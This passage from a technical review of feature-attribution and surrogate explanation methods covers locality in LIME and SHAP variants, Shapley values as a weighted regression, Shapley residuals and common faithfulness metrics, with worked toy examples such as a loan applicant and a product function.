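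*GLIME* and *S-LIME* both address this by drawing samples near x and weighting them equally. *GLIME* offers several local distributions to sample from. *S-LIME* also allows mask values between 0 and 1, so an image patch can fade partly towards black. As the neighbourhood in *S-LIME* shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of f with respect to the simplified features, provided f is smooth. *S-LIME* does not work for text, because a word cannot be partly present.

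Gaudel and colleagues compared LIME and S-LIME, each at the width that gave it the best average R². R² rose from 0.31 with LIME to 0.79 with S-LIME for a neural network on the COMPAS data, and from 0.55 to 0.84 for AlexNet, an image network, on small colour photographs. These gains are hard to interpret because almost any smooth model is close to linear in a small enough region. Better evidence comes from models simple enough that the team knew which features the models used. For a logistic regression on COMPAS, S-LIME found all of those features and LIME found 52%.

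S-LIME had little or no advantage for decision trees and random forests. The gradient of these models is zero almost everywhere, so a very local surrogate correctly returns coefficients of zero. Gaudel and colleagues call such explanations useless and recommend a larger width or a rule-based surrogate.

### Locality in attribution methods

Attribution methods also have a neighbourhood, which is the population that supplies the replacement values. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (*On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, 2021) used a two-feature model to test how local attribution scores are. The model's output is 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, so it jumps at x₁ = 0. They held x₂ at 2 and moved x₁ away from the jump, expecting the score of x₁ to shrink with distance, but the scores from SHAP and tabular LIME stayed the same size at every distance.

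If both features follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the Shapley calculation with marginal replacement gives x₁ a score of 3.75 for every positive value and −3.75 for every negative one. The score is constant on each side because a random replacement for x₁ falls on the other side of the jump half the time, whether x₁ is 0.01 or 3. SHAP's score is therefore correct as a measure of what x₁ contributed compared with the population, and wrong only as a measure of whether a small change in x₁ would matter. LIME's weights have a similar limitation, because they depend on how many features a sample changes and not on how far the values move.

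A linear surrogate fitted to samples close to the explained input did respond to distance, but it wrongly gave x₂ a positive score when x₁ was between −0.4 and 0, because some of the samples fell on the positive side of the jump. The score should have been negative, since x₂ lowers the output wherever x₁ is negative.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which keeps the Shapley formula but gives more weight to replacement values close to the original ones. Its value function is

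v(S) = Σ d_i × f(x_S, r_i) / Σ d_i,

where r_i holds the missing features' values from row i of the reference data, and d_i is a kernel weight that falls as those values get farther from the ones they replace. With a very large width, all the weights are equal and the method gives ordinary SHAP values. As the width goes to zero, so do all the scores, because the input is then compared only with itself. In between, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output in the neighbourhood.

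On the loan model, if all the neighbours with non-negligible weight owe more than £10,000, the applicant's debt scores zero instead of −0.30. Much of the difference between the two columns of the loan table therefore came from the distance over which each method compared her with other applicants. The rest is a difference of units, since Neighbourhood SHAP still returns contributions rather than slopes.

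A real example is a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. For an unusually hot day, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive score, while Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one at small neighbourhood widths. Both signs are consistent with the data, in which temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 overall but −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. The second correlation is weak, so the sign change is better evidence that extra warmth stops increasing rentals than that it deters many people.

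Changing the width requires no new model runs, because the method only reweights existing outputs. The team recommends plotting the scores across a range of widths. It warns that narrow neighbourhoods make the scores more variable where data are sparse, since few rows then carry most of the weight.

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the features around x and measures the variance of the output. Fixing a feature at its original value usually reduces that variance, and the method divides the total reduction among the features with the Shapley formula. For a linear model with coefficient w_i and independent noise, feature i gets the score −w_i² times the variance of its noise. Squaring removes the sign of w_i, so the score measures how strongly a feature affects the output near x, but not in which direction.

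In one experiment, Gajewski and colleagues invented three groups of patients whose response to treatment followed the same formula, then changed the formula for one group. At the centre of an unaffected group, one feature's SHAP score went from positive to negative, while its LIME and VARSHAP scores stayed about the same. They treat this as a flaw in SHAP, but it is also what a comparison with the whole population should produce, because that population includes the altered group.

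In another experiment the output was |x₁ + x₂|, and LIME gave an irrelevant third feature a substantial share of the attribution. The team attributes this to LIME's assumption that the model is locally linear. But Garreau and von Luxburg proved that default tabular LIME gives unused features a weight of zero apart from sampling noise, so that assumption cannot be the full explanation. The experiment used a point near the sharp bend in the function, where upward and downward slopes may cancel. If the true coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were close to zero there, a little noise in the third coefficient could look large by comparison.

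The team then ranked eight configurations of VARSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on three datasets, averaging over all models and metrics. Lower ranks are better.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| VARSHAP, noise setting 0.6 or 1.0 | 3.39 |
| VARSHAP, noise setting 0.3 | 3.64 |
| KernelSHAP, replacements from the data | 3.74 |
| KernelSHAP, baseline of zeros | 4.86 |
| LIME, three sparsity settings | 5.51 to 5.81 |

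These averages combine an explanation's faithfulness with its conciseness and its stability under small changes to the input. VARSHAP leads mainly because of its conciseness and stability. KernelSHAP with replacements from the data ranked first on the three standard faithfulness metrics. But when the same metrics used a black baseline, a version of LIME came first on all three, and that KernelSHAP configuration came last on two. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that VARSHAP is more faithful than LIME.

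### Fidelity against coverage

Sampling close to x solves the problem of vanishing weights, but someone still has to decide how close. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe this choice as a trade-off between how simple the surrogate is, how accurately it imitates the model, and how large a region it covers. For a given level of simplicity, shrinking the region usually makes the surrogate more accurate, but a user learns very little from a surrogate that is accurate only in a tiny region.

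They trained a neural network on the same kind of crescent data as Laugel and colleagues, and fitted linear surrogates to 2,000 points drawn evenly from circles of different sizes around one input. One feature's coefficient was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones. Accuracy improved as the circles shrank, then levelled off. To measure the effect of chance, they also fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to 200 fresh points. The surrogates' accuracy varied slightly less at small radii than at large ones, so a narrow neighbourhood need not be noisy if the samples come from inside it.

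Gaudel and colleagues suggest choosing the width with the highest R², and in their tests the best-fitting surrogates also tended to find more of the features that mattered. But the best width can differ greatly between inputs to the same model. For three inputs to one deep network, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

R² also measures only how well a line fits the region, and the best-fitting region may not be the one the user cares about. The loan applicant's original neighbourhood, with debts within £2,000 of hers, gave a perfect fit and a debt coefficient of zero. Widening it to debts within £10,000 of hers lowers R² to about 0.49 and makes the coefficient about −0.009 per £1,000. If she is thinking of paying off £9,000, the narrow surrogate predicts no change in her score and the wide one predicts a rise of 0.08. The actual rise would be 0.24, enough to get her the loan, so the wide surrogate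 is more accurate here despite its worse fit, though it still greatly underestimates the change.

Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates over a range of neighbourhoods and showing how the accuracy and the coefficients change, much as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend for Shapley values. A coefficient that keeps its sign and rough size across the range is safer to report than one that depends on a single width. When a coefficient varies with the width, as the one for the applicant's debt does, the right width depends on how large a change she has in mind, so it cannot be determined from the model or the data.

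## Are attribution scores the coefficients of a surrogate?

With its widest kernel, LIME gave the card payment's two features their Shapley values. This match occurred only because there were two features, but a different set of weights produces Shapley values for any number of features. Shapley values are therefore the coefficients of a linear surrogate, and several other attribution methods can be described similarly. This doesn't settle whether users should read the scores as coefficients, because a surrogate is meant to make predictions and an attribution may not be.

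### Shapley values as a regression

The regression fits an additive surrogate to v(S), the model's output with only the features in S kept. It finds the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β_i that minimise

Σ μ(S) × [β₀ + Σ β_i − v(S)]²,

where the inner sum runs over the features in S and the outer sum over every set except the empty one and the full one. For those two sets the surrogate has to be exact. It must return the baseline prediction when every feature is missing and f(x) when every feature is present. The weights are known as the Shapley kernel:

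μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ].

Here (d choose |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) uses an equivalent form, 1/(d − 2 choose |S| − 1), which is d times as large and gives the same scores.

In the fraud example, the kernel gives the two single-feature sets a weight of 0.5 each. The intercept must be 0.10 and the coefficients must add up to 0.70. Matching both single-feature outputs exactly would require coefficients of 0.60 for the country and 0.40 for the currency, which add up to 0.30 too much. Because the two weights are equal, least squares subtracts 0.15 from each coefficient, which gives the Shapley values, 0.45 and 0.25.

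In 2017, Lundberg and Lee presented the kernel as the choice that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values when LIME's complexity penalty is removed. While preparing the paper, they discovered that Charnes and three co-authors had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a 2025 thesis, proves the theorem again and corrects parts of Lundberg and Lee's proof.

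The Shapley kernel looks very different from LIME's. The table compares them for ten features, with LIME's kernel width set to 0.75√d and D² equal to the number of features removed.

| Features removed | Shapley weight of each mask | LIME weight of each mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.20 |

The Shapley surrogate is not local if "local" means accurate mainly near x. LIME's weights fall with distance from x, whereas the Shapley weights are symmetric. With ten features, a mask that removes nine has the same weight as one that removes a single feature, and 70 times the weight of one that removes five. The surrogate must also match the model exactly at the baseline, which is the mask farthest from x.

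*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) outlines a proof that, among weights that depend only on the size of a set, only the Shapley kernel makes the regression reproduce the Shapley values. Both the Shapley formula and the regression are linear in the values v(S), so it is enough to check value functions that equal 1 for one set S and 0 for all others. Suppose S contains s of the d features, with s between 1 and d − 1. The Shapley formula gives each member of S a score of 1/[s × (d choose s)], and the regression gives each member a coefficient proportional to μ(S) × (d − s). The two agree for every size only if μ(S) is proportional to 1/[(d choose s) × s × (d − s)], which is the Shapley kernel. They also agree for the empty and full sets, because symmetry and the constraints give every feature the same score under both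 calculations.

The constraints depend only on f(x) and the baseline prediction, so KernelSHAP's scores sum to the difference between the two however few masks it samples. Completeness is therefore no evidence that KernelSHAP has used enough masks. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran it 250 times on one census prediction and found that nearly all of the error came from random variation between samples rather than systematic bias. Pairing each mask with its opposite, which keeps exactly the features the first one removes, reduced that variation considerably.

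### Three surrogates for one product

The function f = x₁ × x₂ shows what it means to treat attribution scores as a surrogate. With the explained input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

Occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, because removing either one reduces the output to 0. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.5. A least-squares fit that weights the four masks equally also gives slopes of 0.5, but with an intercept of −0.25. Subtracting the score of each removed feature from f(x) = 1 turns the occlusion scores into a surrogate.

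| Features kept | Model | Occlusion | Shapley | Equal-weight fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The equal-weight fit has half the mean squared error of the Shapley surrogate, but it predicts 0.75 for the input it is supposed to explain. The Shapley surrogate is exact for that input and for the baseline, and is off by 0.5 when exactly one feature is missing. Occlusion has the largest mean squared error of the three, but it is wrong only when both features are missing.

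The predictions also depend on the starting point. Adding the occlusion scores to the baseline output instead would predict an output of 2 when both features are present. Shapley scores give the same predictions whether the user starts from the input or the baseline, because they add up to exactly the difference between the two outputs. This property, completeness, lets a user read Shapley scores as a surrogate without specifying a starting point.

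With three features, equal weights no longer give the Shapley values. For the product of three features, all equal to 1, the equal-weight slopes are 0.25 each and the Shapley values are one third each. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) credits Hammer and Holzman with proving that equal weights give the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value is a feature's average effect over all sets of the other features, with each set counted equally, whereas the Shapley value averages the effect over all orders in which the features can be added.

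Faigle and Grabisch also proved, more generally, that any rule that computes scores linearly from the values v(S) is the solution to some least-squares problem. Part of the proof is almost trivial, because any vector of scores is the closest vector to itself. The fact that a method solves a regression is therefore little evidence that it approximates the model. The Shapley regression is more informative because its targets are outputs of the model, so its coefficients can be used to make checkable predictions about what will happen when features are removed.

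### Eight methods as approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this view to gradient methods. They define local function approximation as finding

g* = argmin over g in G of the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z.

G is a class of simple models, ξ is a random alteration drawn from the neighbourhood Z, and ℓ is a loss that measures how much f and g disagree on the altered input. A valid loss averages zero only if f and g agree on the whole neighbourhood. Specifying a method means choosing G, Z, ℓ and whether to add ξ to the values of x or multiply them by it.

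Han and colleagues fit eight methods into this definition, all with linear surrogates. The eight include C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise to the input, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's slope by its value.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | Result for a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Normal noise, shrinking to zero | Gradient matching | w |
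| SmoothGrad | Normal noise | Gradient matching | w |
| C-LIME | Normal noise | Squared error | w |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by one random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | w × x |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with factors approaching 1 | Gradient matching | w × x |
| LIME | Masks, with more weight near x | Squared error | w × x |
| KernelSHAP | Masks, with Shapley weights | Squared error | w × x |
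| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Squared error | w × x |

Gradient matching compares the gradients of f and g instead of their outputs. A linear g has the same gradient w everywhere, so the loss is smallest when w is as close as possible, on average, to the gradients of f across the neighbourhood. For squared distance, the best w is the mean of those gradients. If the neighbourhood consists of copies of x with normal noise added, this mean is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise shrinks to zero, the mean becomes the gradient of f at x.

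For Integrated Gradients, the alteration multiplies the features by a factor that runs from 0 to 1, so the altered inputs lie on the straight line from a baseline of zeros to x. The framework measures the slope with respect to each feature's factor. By the chain rule, this slope is the ordinary gradient times x_i, and averaging it along the line gives the Integrated Gradients formula.

C-LIME and SmoothGrad show the overlap between the two families especially clearly. C-LIME is a surrogate method by construction and fits a line to the model's outputs on noisy inputs, while SmoothGrad, usually considered an attribution method, averages gradients. With the same noise and enough samples, C-LIME's coefficients and SmoothGrad's scores converge to the same values. Gradient matching leaves out the intercept, so SmoothGrad's scores can be used to predict the model's output only after someone supplies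 one.

Han and colleagues tested the theory by explaining 100 test inputs with seven of the methods, once with standard software and once by fitting the corresponding surrogate. For a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 national statistics, the two versions of each method gave similar explanations.

The mask methods in the table do not fit the definition exactly. Han and colleagues require f and g to take the same kind of input, and they acknowledge that fitting a surrogate on zeros and ones to a model of continuous features is not true function approximation. Occlusion fits the definition even less well, because its surrogate fits the drops in output rather than the outputs. Approximating v, which takes masks, instead of f removes the mismatch in inputs, but the surrogate then describes the model together with a baseline rather than the model alone.

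Several popular methods have no place in the framework at all:

- Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad can produce attributions that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain, according to earlier work that Han and colleagues cite.
- DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation change the rules for passing gradients back through a network. Two networks that compute the same function can then get different scores, so the scores cannot be an approximation of that function.
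- Methods that report only the size of each gradient cannot recover a negative weight.

Lundberg and Lee count DeepLIFT among their "additive feature attribution methods" because its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input. Scores can therefore have the additive form of a surrogate even when they were not obtained by fitting one to the model.

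### Weights or weights times input

The last column of the table divides the eight methods into two groups. For a linear model f = Σ w_i x_i, the methods that add noise return the weights w, and the others return each weight times its feature's value. If a feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 4, the first group scores it 3 and the second scores it 12.

Both numbers come from the same line. A surrogate of the input needs a coefficient of 3, because the output rises by 3 for each unit of the feature. A surrogate of the mask needs a coefficient of 12, because the output rises by 12 when the mask changes from 0, where the feature is missing, to 1, where it has its full value of 4. Han and colleagues show that if g took the altered input instead of the mask, the mask methods would also return 3. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models covers other baselines. With independent features,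 the SHAP value is w_i × (x_i − the average of feature i), so a zero baseline is the case where the average is zero.

In the loan example, this conversion makes the two methods agree on income but not on debt. The applicant's income is £2,000 below the baseline, so dividing its attribution score of −0.02 by −2 gives 0.01 per £1,000, which is exactly the surrogate's coefficient. Her debt is £10,000 above the baseline, so dividing its score of −0.30 by 10 gives −0.03 per £1,000, whereas the surrogate's coefficient is zero. No change of units can remove this difference, because the two methods cover different ranges of debt.

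Han and colleagues turn the linear case into a test called model recovery. If f belongs to the simple class G, the method should return f exactly for at least one neighbourhood of the type it uses. They confirmed the theoretical results on a linear regression for life expectancy, where SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recovered the weights and the other methods returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. For continuous features, they therefore recommend methods that add noise, or a modified Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by x. For binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. They found none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values.

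This is a weak reason to prefer one group. For someone who asks what a feature contributed compared with a baseline of zero, the right answer is 12, and 3 would be wrong. The linear test also can't show whether a neighbourhood was well chosen, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so every reasonable neighbourhood gives the same line.

Han and colleagues give one example in which the masks themselves are the problem. Suppose f is a sum of terms of the form sin(w_i x_i), and each w_i x_i is a multiple of π. Every term is then zero, both at the feature's actual value and at a baseline of zero. No mask changes the output, so a mask method treats f as flat, however steeply it rises and falls between those two values.

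### Masks against noise

At (1, 1), the product f = x₁ × x₂ shows the effect of the neighbourhood separately from that of units, since multiplying a score by an input of 1 leaves it unchanged. The gradient there is (1, 1), the same as the occlusion scores. If both features fall to 0.9, the model returns 0.81.

| Surrogate | Mean squared error over the four masks | Prediction at (0.9, 0.9) | Error |
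|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes of 1 (occlusion and gradient) | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Shapley | 0.125 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Equal-weight fit | 0.0625 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The surrogates' ranking by accuracy on small changes to x is the exact reverse of their ranking on removals. The surrogate with the largest error over the masks is nearly perfect close to x.

The neighbourhood a method uses therefore matters more than whether it is called an attribution or a surrogate method. LIME for images and text belongs with KernelSHAP and occlusion, because all three mask parts of the input and their scores predict the effect of removing those parts. LIME for tables can behave more like SmoothGrad if it does not bin the features and its samples stay close to x. Krishna and colleagues' results on photographs fit this pattern. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they used the same image segments, even though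 LIME is usually called a surrogate method and KernelSHAP an attribution method.

Han and colleagues found similar clusters for life expectancy. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input formed another group. This split partly reflects a difference in units, because the comparison used raw scores. Weights would differ from weights times inputs even for a linear model, where the choice of neighbourhood makes no difference. Han and colleagues also report that each group did better in tests that altered inputs the way its own methods do.

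### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues state the dependence on neighbourhoods as a theorem. Let

Δ(f, G) = min over g in G of the max over all inputs of the loss between f and g.

Δ(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error any simple model can achieve over the whole input space. According to the theorem, if an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in some neighbourhood of x, there is always another neighbourhood of x in which its largest loss is at least Δ(f, G).

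The proof takes three steps:

1. Search the whole input space for the input on which g* does worst, and call it x_adv.
2. Define the new neighbourhood as the straight line from x to x_adv, with every point on it equally likely.
3. The largest loss of g* on this line is its largest loss anywhere, because the line contains x_adv. That cannot be smaller than Δ(f, G), since Δ(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G can achieve.

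For the product, let both features range from 0 to 1 and use the absolute error as the loss. Any linear g satisfies g(1,1) + g(0,0) = g(1,0) + g(0,1). The model's outputs give 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the absolute errors at the four corners must sum to at least 1, and at least one must be 0.25 or more. The equal-weight fit achieves this minimum, with an error of 0.25 at every corner, so Δ(f, G) = 0.25. For the surrogate with slopes of 1, x_adv is (0, 0), where its error is 1. The bad neighbourhood in the proof is the diagonal from (1, 1) to (0, 0).

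The theorem is correct but weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest loss, so one badly predicted point makes a neighbourhood count as bad, even if the average loss is tiny. That point may also be irrelevant. For example, the theorem would still apply if a surrogate for the loan applicant failed only for people with a hundred times her income. If f belongs to G, then Δ(f, G) is zero and the guarantee is trivial, because every loss is at least zero.

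The theorem also does not compare methods. It evaluates one fixed explanation in a new neighbourhood, but a user who cared about that neighbourhood could run the method again there. The proof also does not show that a rival explanation would do better on the line to x_adv. One method could in principle be the most accurate in every neighbourhood that people actually use without contradicting the theorem. The product example is better evidence of a real trade-off, because the ranking of specific surrogates reverses between two neighbourhoods that people do use.

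Han and colleagues conclude from the theorem that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood, and that advice still holds. If a model is not linear, an explanation that fits it well in one place may fit it badly elsewhere.

### Credit instead of approximation

Defenders of Shapley values can reject the comparison by arguing that an attribution divides up an output that has already occurred, much as partners divide a year's profit. If two partners earn £100 together and neither could have earned anything alone, £50 each is a fair division, but it doesn't imply that either partner would have earned £50 alone. On this view, the Shapley surrogate's error of 0.5 when one feature is missing from the product doesn't count as an error, because the scores are not predictions.

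Sarpong and Commey describe attribution as distributing credit or blame for a prediction. They argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundberg and Lee add an axiom called consistency to the case for Shapley values. It requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same for every set of other features. They show that additive methods whose scores differ from Shapley values must violate either completeness or consistency, and that LIME does so with its usual settings.

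They also tested whether the scores match the way people assign credit. Participants learned of a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Participants then divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In this experiment and another about sharing prize money, people's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the other methods.

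The Shapley value of each symptom here is 1, the average of +5 when it comes first and −3 when it comes second. That is a natural way to divide a score of 2 between two symptoms that play the same part. But these values make a very poor surrogate, because they predict that curing the cough would lower the score from 2 to 1, when the score would rise to 5. The experiment therefore supports Shapley values as a division of credit, which is what Lundberg and Lee asked for, but not as an approximation.

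The mathematics allows attribution scores to be read either as a surrogate's coefficients or as a fair division of the model's output among the features. A regression and a set of axioms can lead to the same scores, but the two derivations do not make the scores useful for the same things. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, observe that attractive mathematical properties are not enough to justify Shapley values, because the scores must also suit the purpose of the explanation. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs predictions of how changes would affect the decision, and a fair division of the refusal among the features does not supply them.

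### What an additive summary leaves out

*Shapley Residuals*, a later paper by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), measures how much information the scores lose. A feature's effect can differ for each set of other features, but its Shapley value is a single number. That number captures the effect fully only if the effect is the same for every set; otherwise it leaves a residual.

To calculate the remainder, draw each mask as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two masks that differ in one feature. For feature i, label each edge where i joins with the resulting change in v, and label all other edges zero. Call these labels ∇_i v. Then find the value function v_i, equal to zero for the empty set, whose own changes along the edges come closest to the labels in least squares. Its value for the full set is the Shapley value of i. The Shapley residual is the difference that remains:

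r_i = ∇_i v − ∇v_i.

For x₁ in the product, the labels are 0 where x₁ joins the empty set and 1 where it joins x₂. The closest v₁ is 0.5 on the full set, as expected, and changes by 0.25 and 0.75 along those two edges. The residual has size 0.25 on each of the square's four edges. The model (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the same Shapley values at (1, 1) but zero residuals, so only the residuals distinguish it from the product.

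This calculation is also a least-squares problem, but it fits changes along edges, all weighted equally, whereas KernelSHAP fits outputs weighted by the Shapley kernel. Both give Shapley values, so the scores do not belong to one particular neighbourhood. This counts against treating the Shapley kernel as the one range of inputs that the scores describe.

A feature can affect a decision and still get an attribution score of zero. Kumar and colleagues use a made-up admissions model, f = g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, d is 1 or −1 for the two departments, and applicants are admitted if f is above zero. For the department with d = 1, the model rejects a woman because f = 0 but would admit a man because f = 2. If both features average zero and are independent, the woman's gender adds 1 to the expected output when the department is unknown and subtracts 1 when it is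 known. The Shapley value of her gender is the average of these two effects, which is zero, even though changing it would reverse the decision.

The same cancellation occurred in a decision tree that used the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. For one reading at ten o'clock, the light level raised the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40 if the hour was unknown, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 if the hour was known. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, about −0.04, which looks negligible. The large residual is a sign that substantial effects in opposite directions have cancelled.

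Residuals can also show which features interact. For f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero, all three Shapley values are 1, as they are for x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Of the three features, only x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals. The residual for x₂ and x₃ taken together is zero, so they interact only with each other.

With conditional replacement, even a linear model can have residuals, because the residuals then also reflect correlations in the data. For x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), where the features average zero and have a correlation of α, the Shapley values are 1 + α and 3 − α. As α approaches 1, both scores approach 2, even though the model responds three times as strongly to x₂ as to x₁. The residuals grow in proportion to α.

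A large residual for Shapley scores, like a low R² for a LIME surrogate, indicates that an additive summary fits badly, but the residual takes much more computation. Kumar and colleagues' method needs v for all 2^d masks, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features, and they had not yet tested whether people make better decisions with it. Anyone who has computed all those values can also look up the effect of any removal directly instead of using a surrogate to predict it.

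## What do the common faithfulness metrics measure?

Evaluators usually test an explanation on a selection of altered inputs rather than on every possible mask. Shanklin and colleagues describe each metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with x, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The scheme covers only tests of a fixed model, not tests that retrain it.

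Below, f(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the card payment's fraud score. N is the full set of features, T is the set of k features the explanation ranks highest, and v(S) is again the model's output when only the features in S keep their values. Most of these metrics assume that a higher f supports the output, so to explain the loan applicant's refusal, the evaluator would use 1 minus her credit score.

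### Removing or keeping the top features

Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the evaluator removes the top-ranked features:

COMP = f(x) − v(N \ T).

Sufficiency is the fall in output when the evaluator keeps only those features and removes the rest:

SUFF = f(x) − v(T).

DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text classifiers. An explanation counts as faithful if its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low. For the card payment with k = 1, an explanation that ranks the country first has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.10. If it ranks the currency first, the two numbers swap, because keeping T is the same as removing everything else. The sufficiency of the top features is therefore the comprehensiveness of the features left out. Accordingly, Subhash and colleagues treat comprehensiveness as a check for false positives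 (unimportant features ranked near the top) and sufficiency as a check for false negatives (important features left out).

Shanklin and colleagues use the signed fall in output, while Subhash and colleagues use its absolute value, and this difference can change how explanations rank. Suppose the model outputs 0.80 for the full input and 0.90 for the top features alone. Lower sufficiency is better, so this explanation ranks above one that reproduces the output exactly under the signed formula (−0.10), but below it under the absolute formula (0.10).

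Both metrics also depend on k. To avoid relying on one value, evaluators often remove features in ranked order and average the results. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in output over the first L removals:

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [f(x) − v(N \ T_k)], for k from 0 to L,

where T_k holds the top k features. For the card payment, removing the country first gives (0 + 0.30 + 0.70)/3 = 0.33, and removing the currency first gives 0.27.

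A deletion curve plots the output itself as features are removed, and its score is the area under the curve, so lower is better. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the features in ranked order. A larger area is better here, because restoring the most important features first should bring the output back quickly. With the same replacement values and averaging weights, AOPC equals f(x) minus the deletion area. In practice, the replacements differ. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the original AOPC experiments filled 9 × 9 blocks of an image with random pixels, while the original deletion test set pixels to zero and the insertion test started from a blurred copy.

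### Adding noise to the top features

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, built a public benchmark that compares six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on seven real datasets and one synthetic one. Two of its metrics add random noise to features instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average size of the change in output when the noise affects only the top-ranked features:

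PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x + ε_T)|,

where ε_T is normally distributed noise on the features in T and zero elsewhere. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same quantity with noise on all the other features. PGI should be high and PGU low, and the benchmark combines the results for different values of k into an area under the curve.

On the loan model, PGI and comprehensiveness favour different rankings. With k = 1 and the typical applicant as the baseline, ranking debt first gives a comprehensiveness of 0.30, while ranking income first gives only 0.02. If the noise for PGI has a standard deviation of £1,000, the applicant's debt of £15,000 stays above £10,000 in practically every sample, so ranking debt first gives a PGI of about zero. Ranking income first gives about 0.008. PGI with narrow noise measures the model's sensitivity near x, whereas comprehensiveness measures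 the effect of moving to the baseline.

Papers do not always calculate PGI the same way. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) notes that some papers compute it for one set of top features and others average it over many sets. For text, *In-Context Explainers* (2023) deletes words instead of adding noise. It deletes the top words for PGI and all the others for PGU. These versions are the same as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, except that they use absolute values.

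### Comparing scores with changes in the output

The metrics so far use an explanation only to choose features. Faithfulness correlation also uses the scores themselves. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

FC = corr( Σ φ_i over i in S, f(x) − v(N \ S) ),

where φ_i is the score of feature i and the correlation runs over sets S of a fixed size n. In plain terms, it measures whether sets of features with higher total scores cause larger falls in output when the evaluator replaces them with baseline values. There are usually too many sets to try them all, so Bhatt and his co-authors take a random sample, and they warn that the result may be inaccurate.

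The faithfulness estimate removes one feature at a time and correlates each score with the resulting fall in output:

FE = corr( φ_i, f(x) − v(N \ {i}) ), over all features i.

It is faithfulness correlation with n = 1.

Doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves it unchanged, because all the sets have the same size. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 therefore get the same result as scores of 1, 0 and −1, although the first list implies that the third feature raises the output and the second implies that it lowers it.

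Infidelity is stricter. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

INFD = average of [ Σ I_i φ_i − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²,

where I is the amount that the evaluator subtracts from the input, drawn from a chosen distribution. Lower is better. The distribution might move every feature to the baseline, move random subsets there, or use a noisy baseline. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing whole squares, because a model loses little information when isolated pixels disappear and their neighbours remain. Each distribution has its own best-scoring explanation. If the only change moves every feature to the baseline, the infidelity is zero exactly when the predicted changes satisfy completeness.

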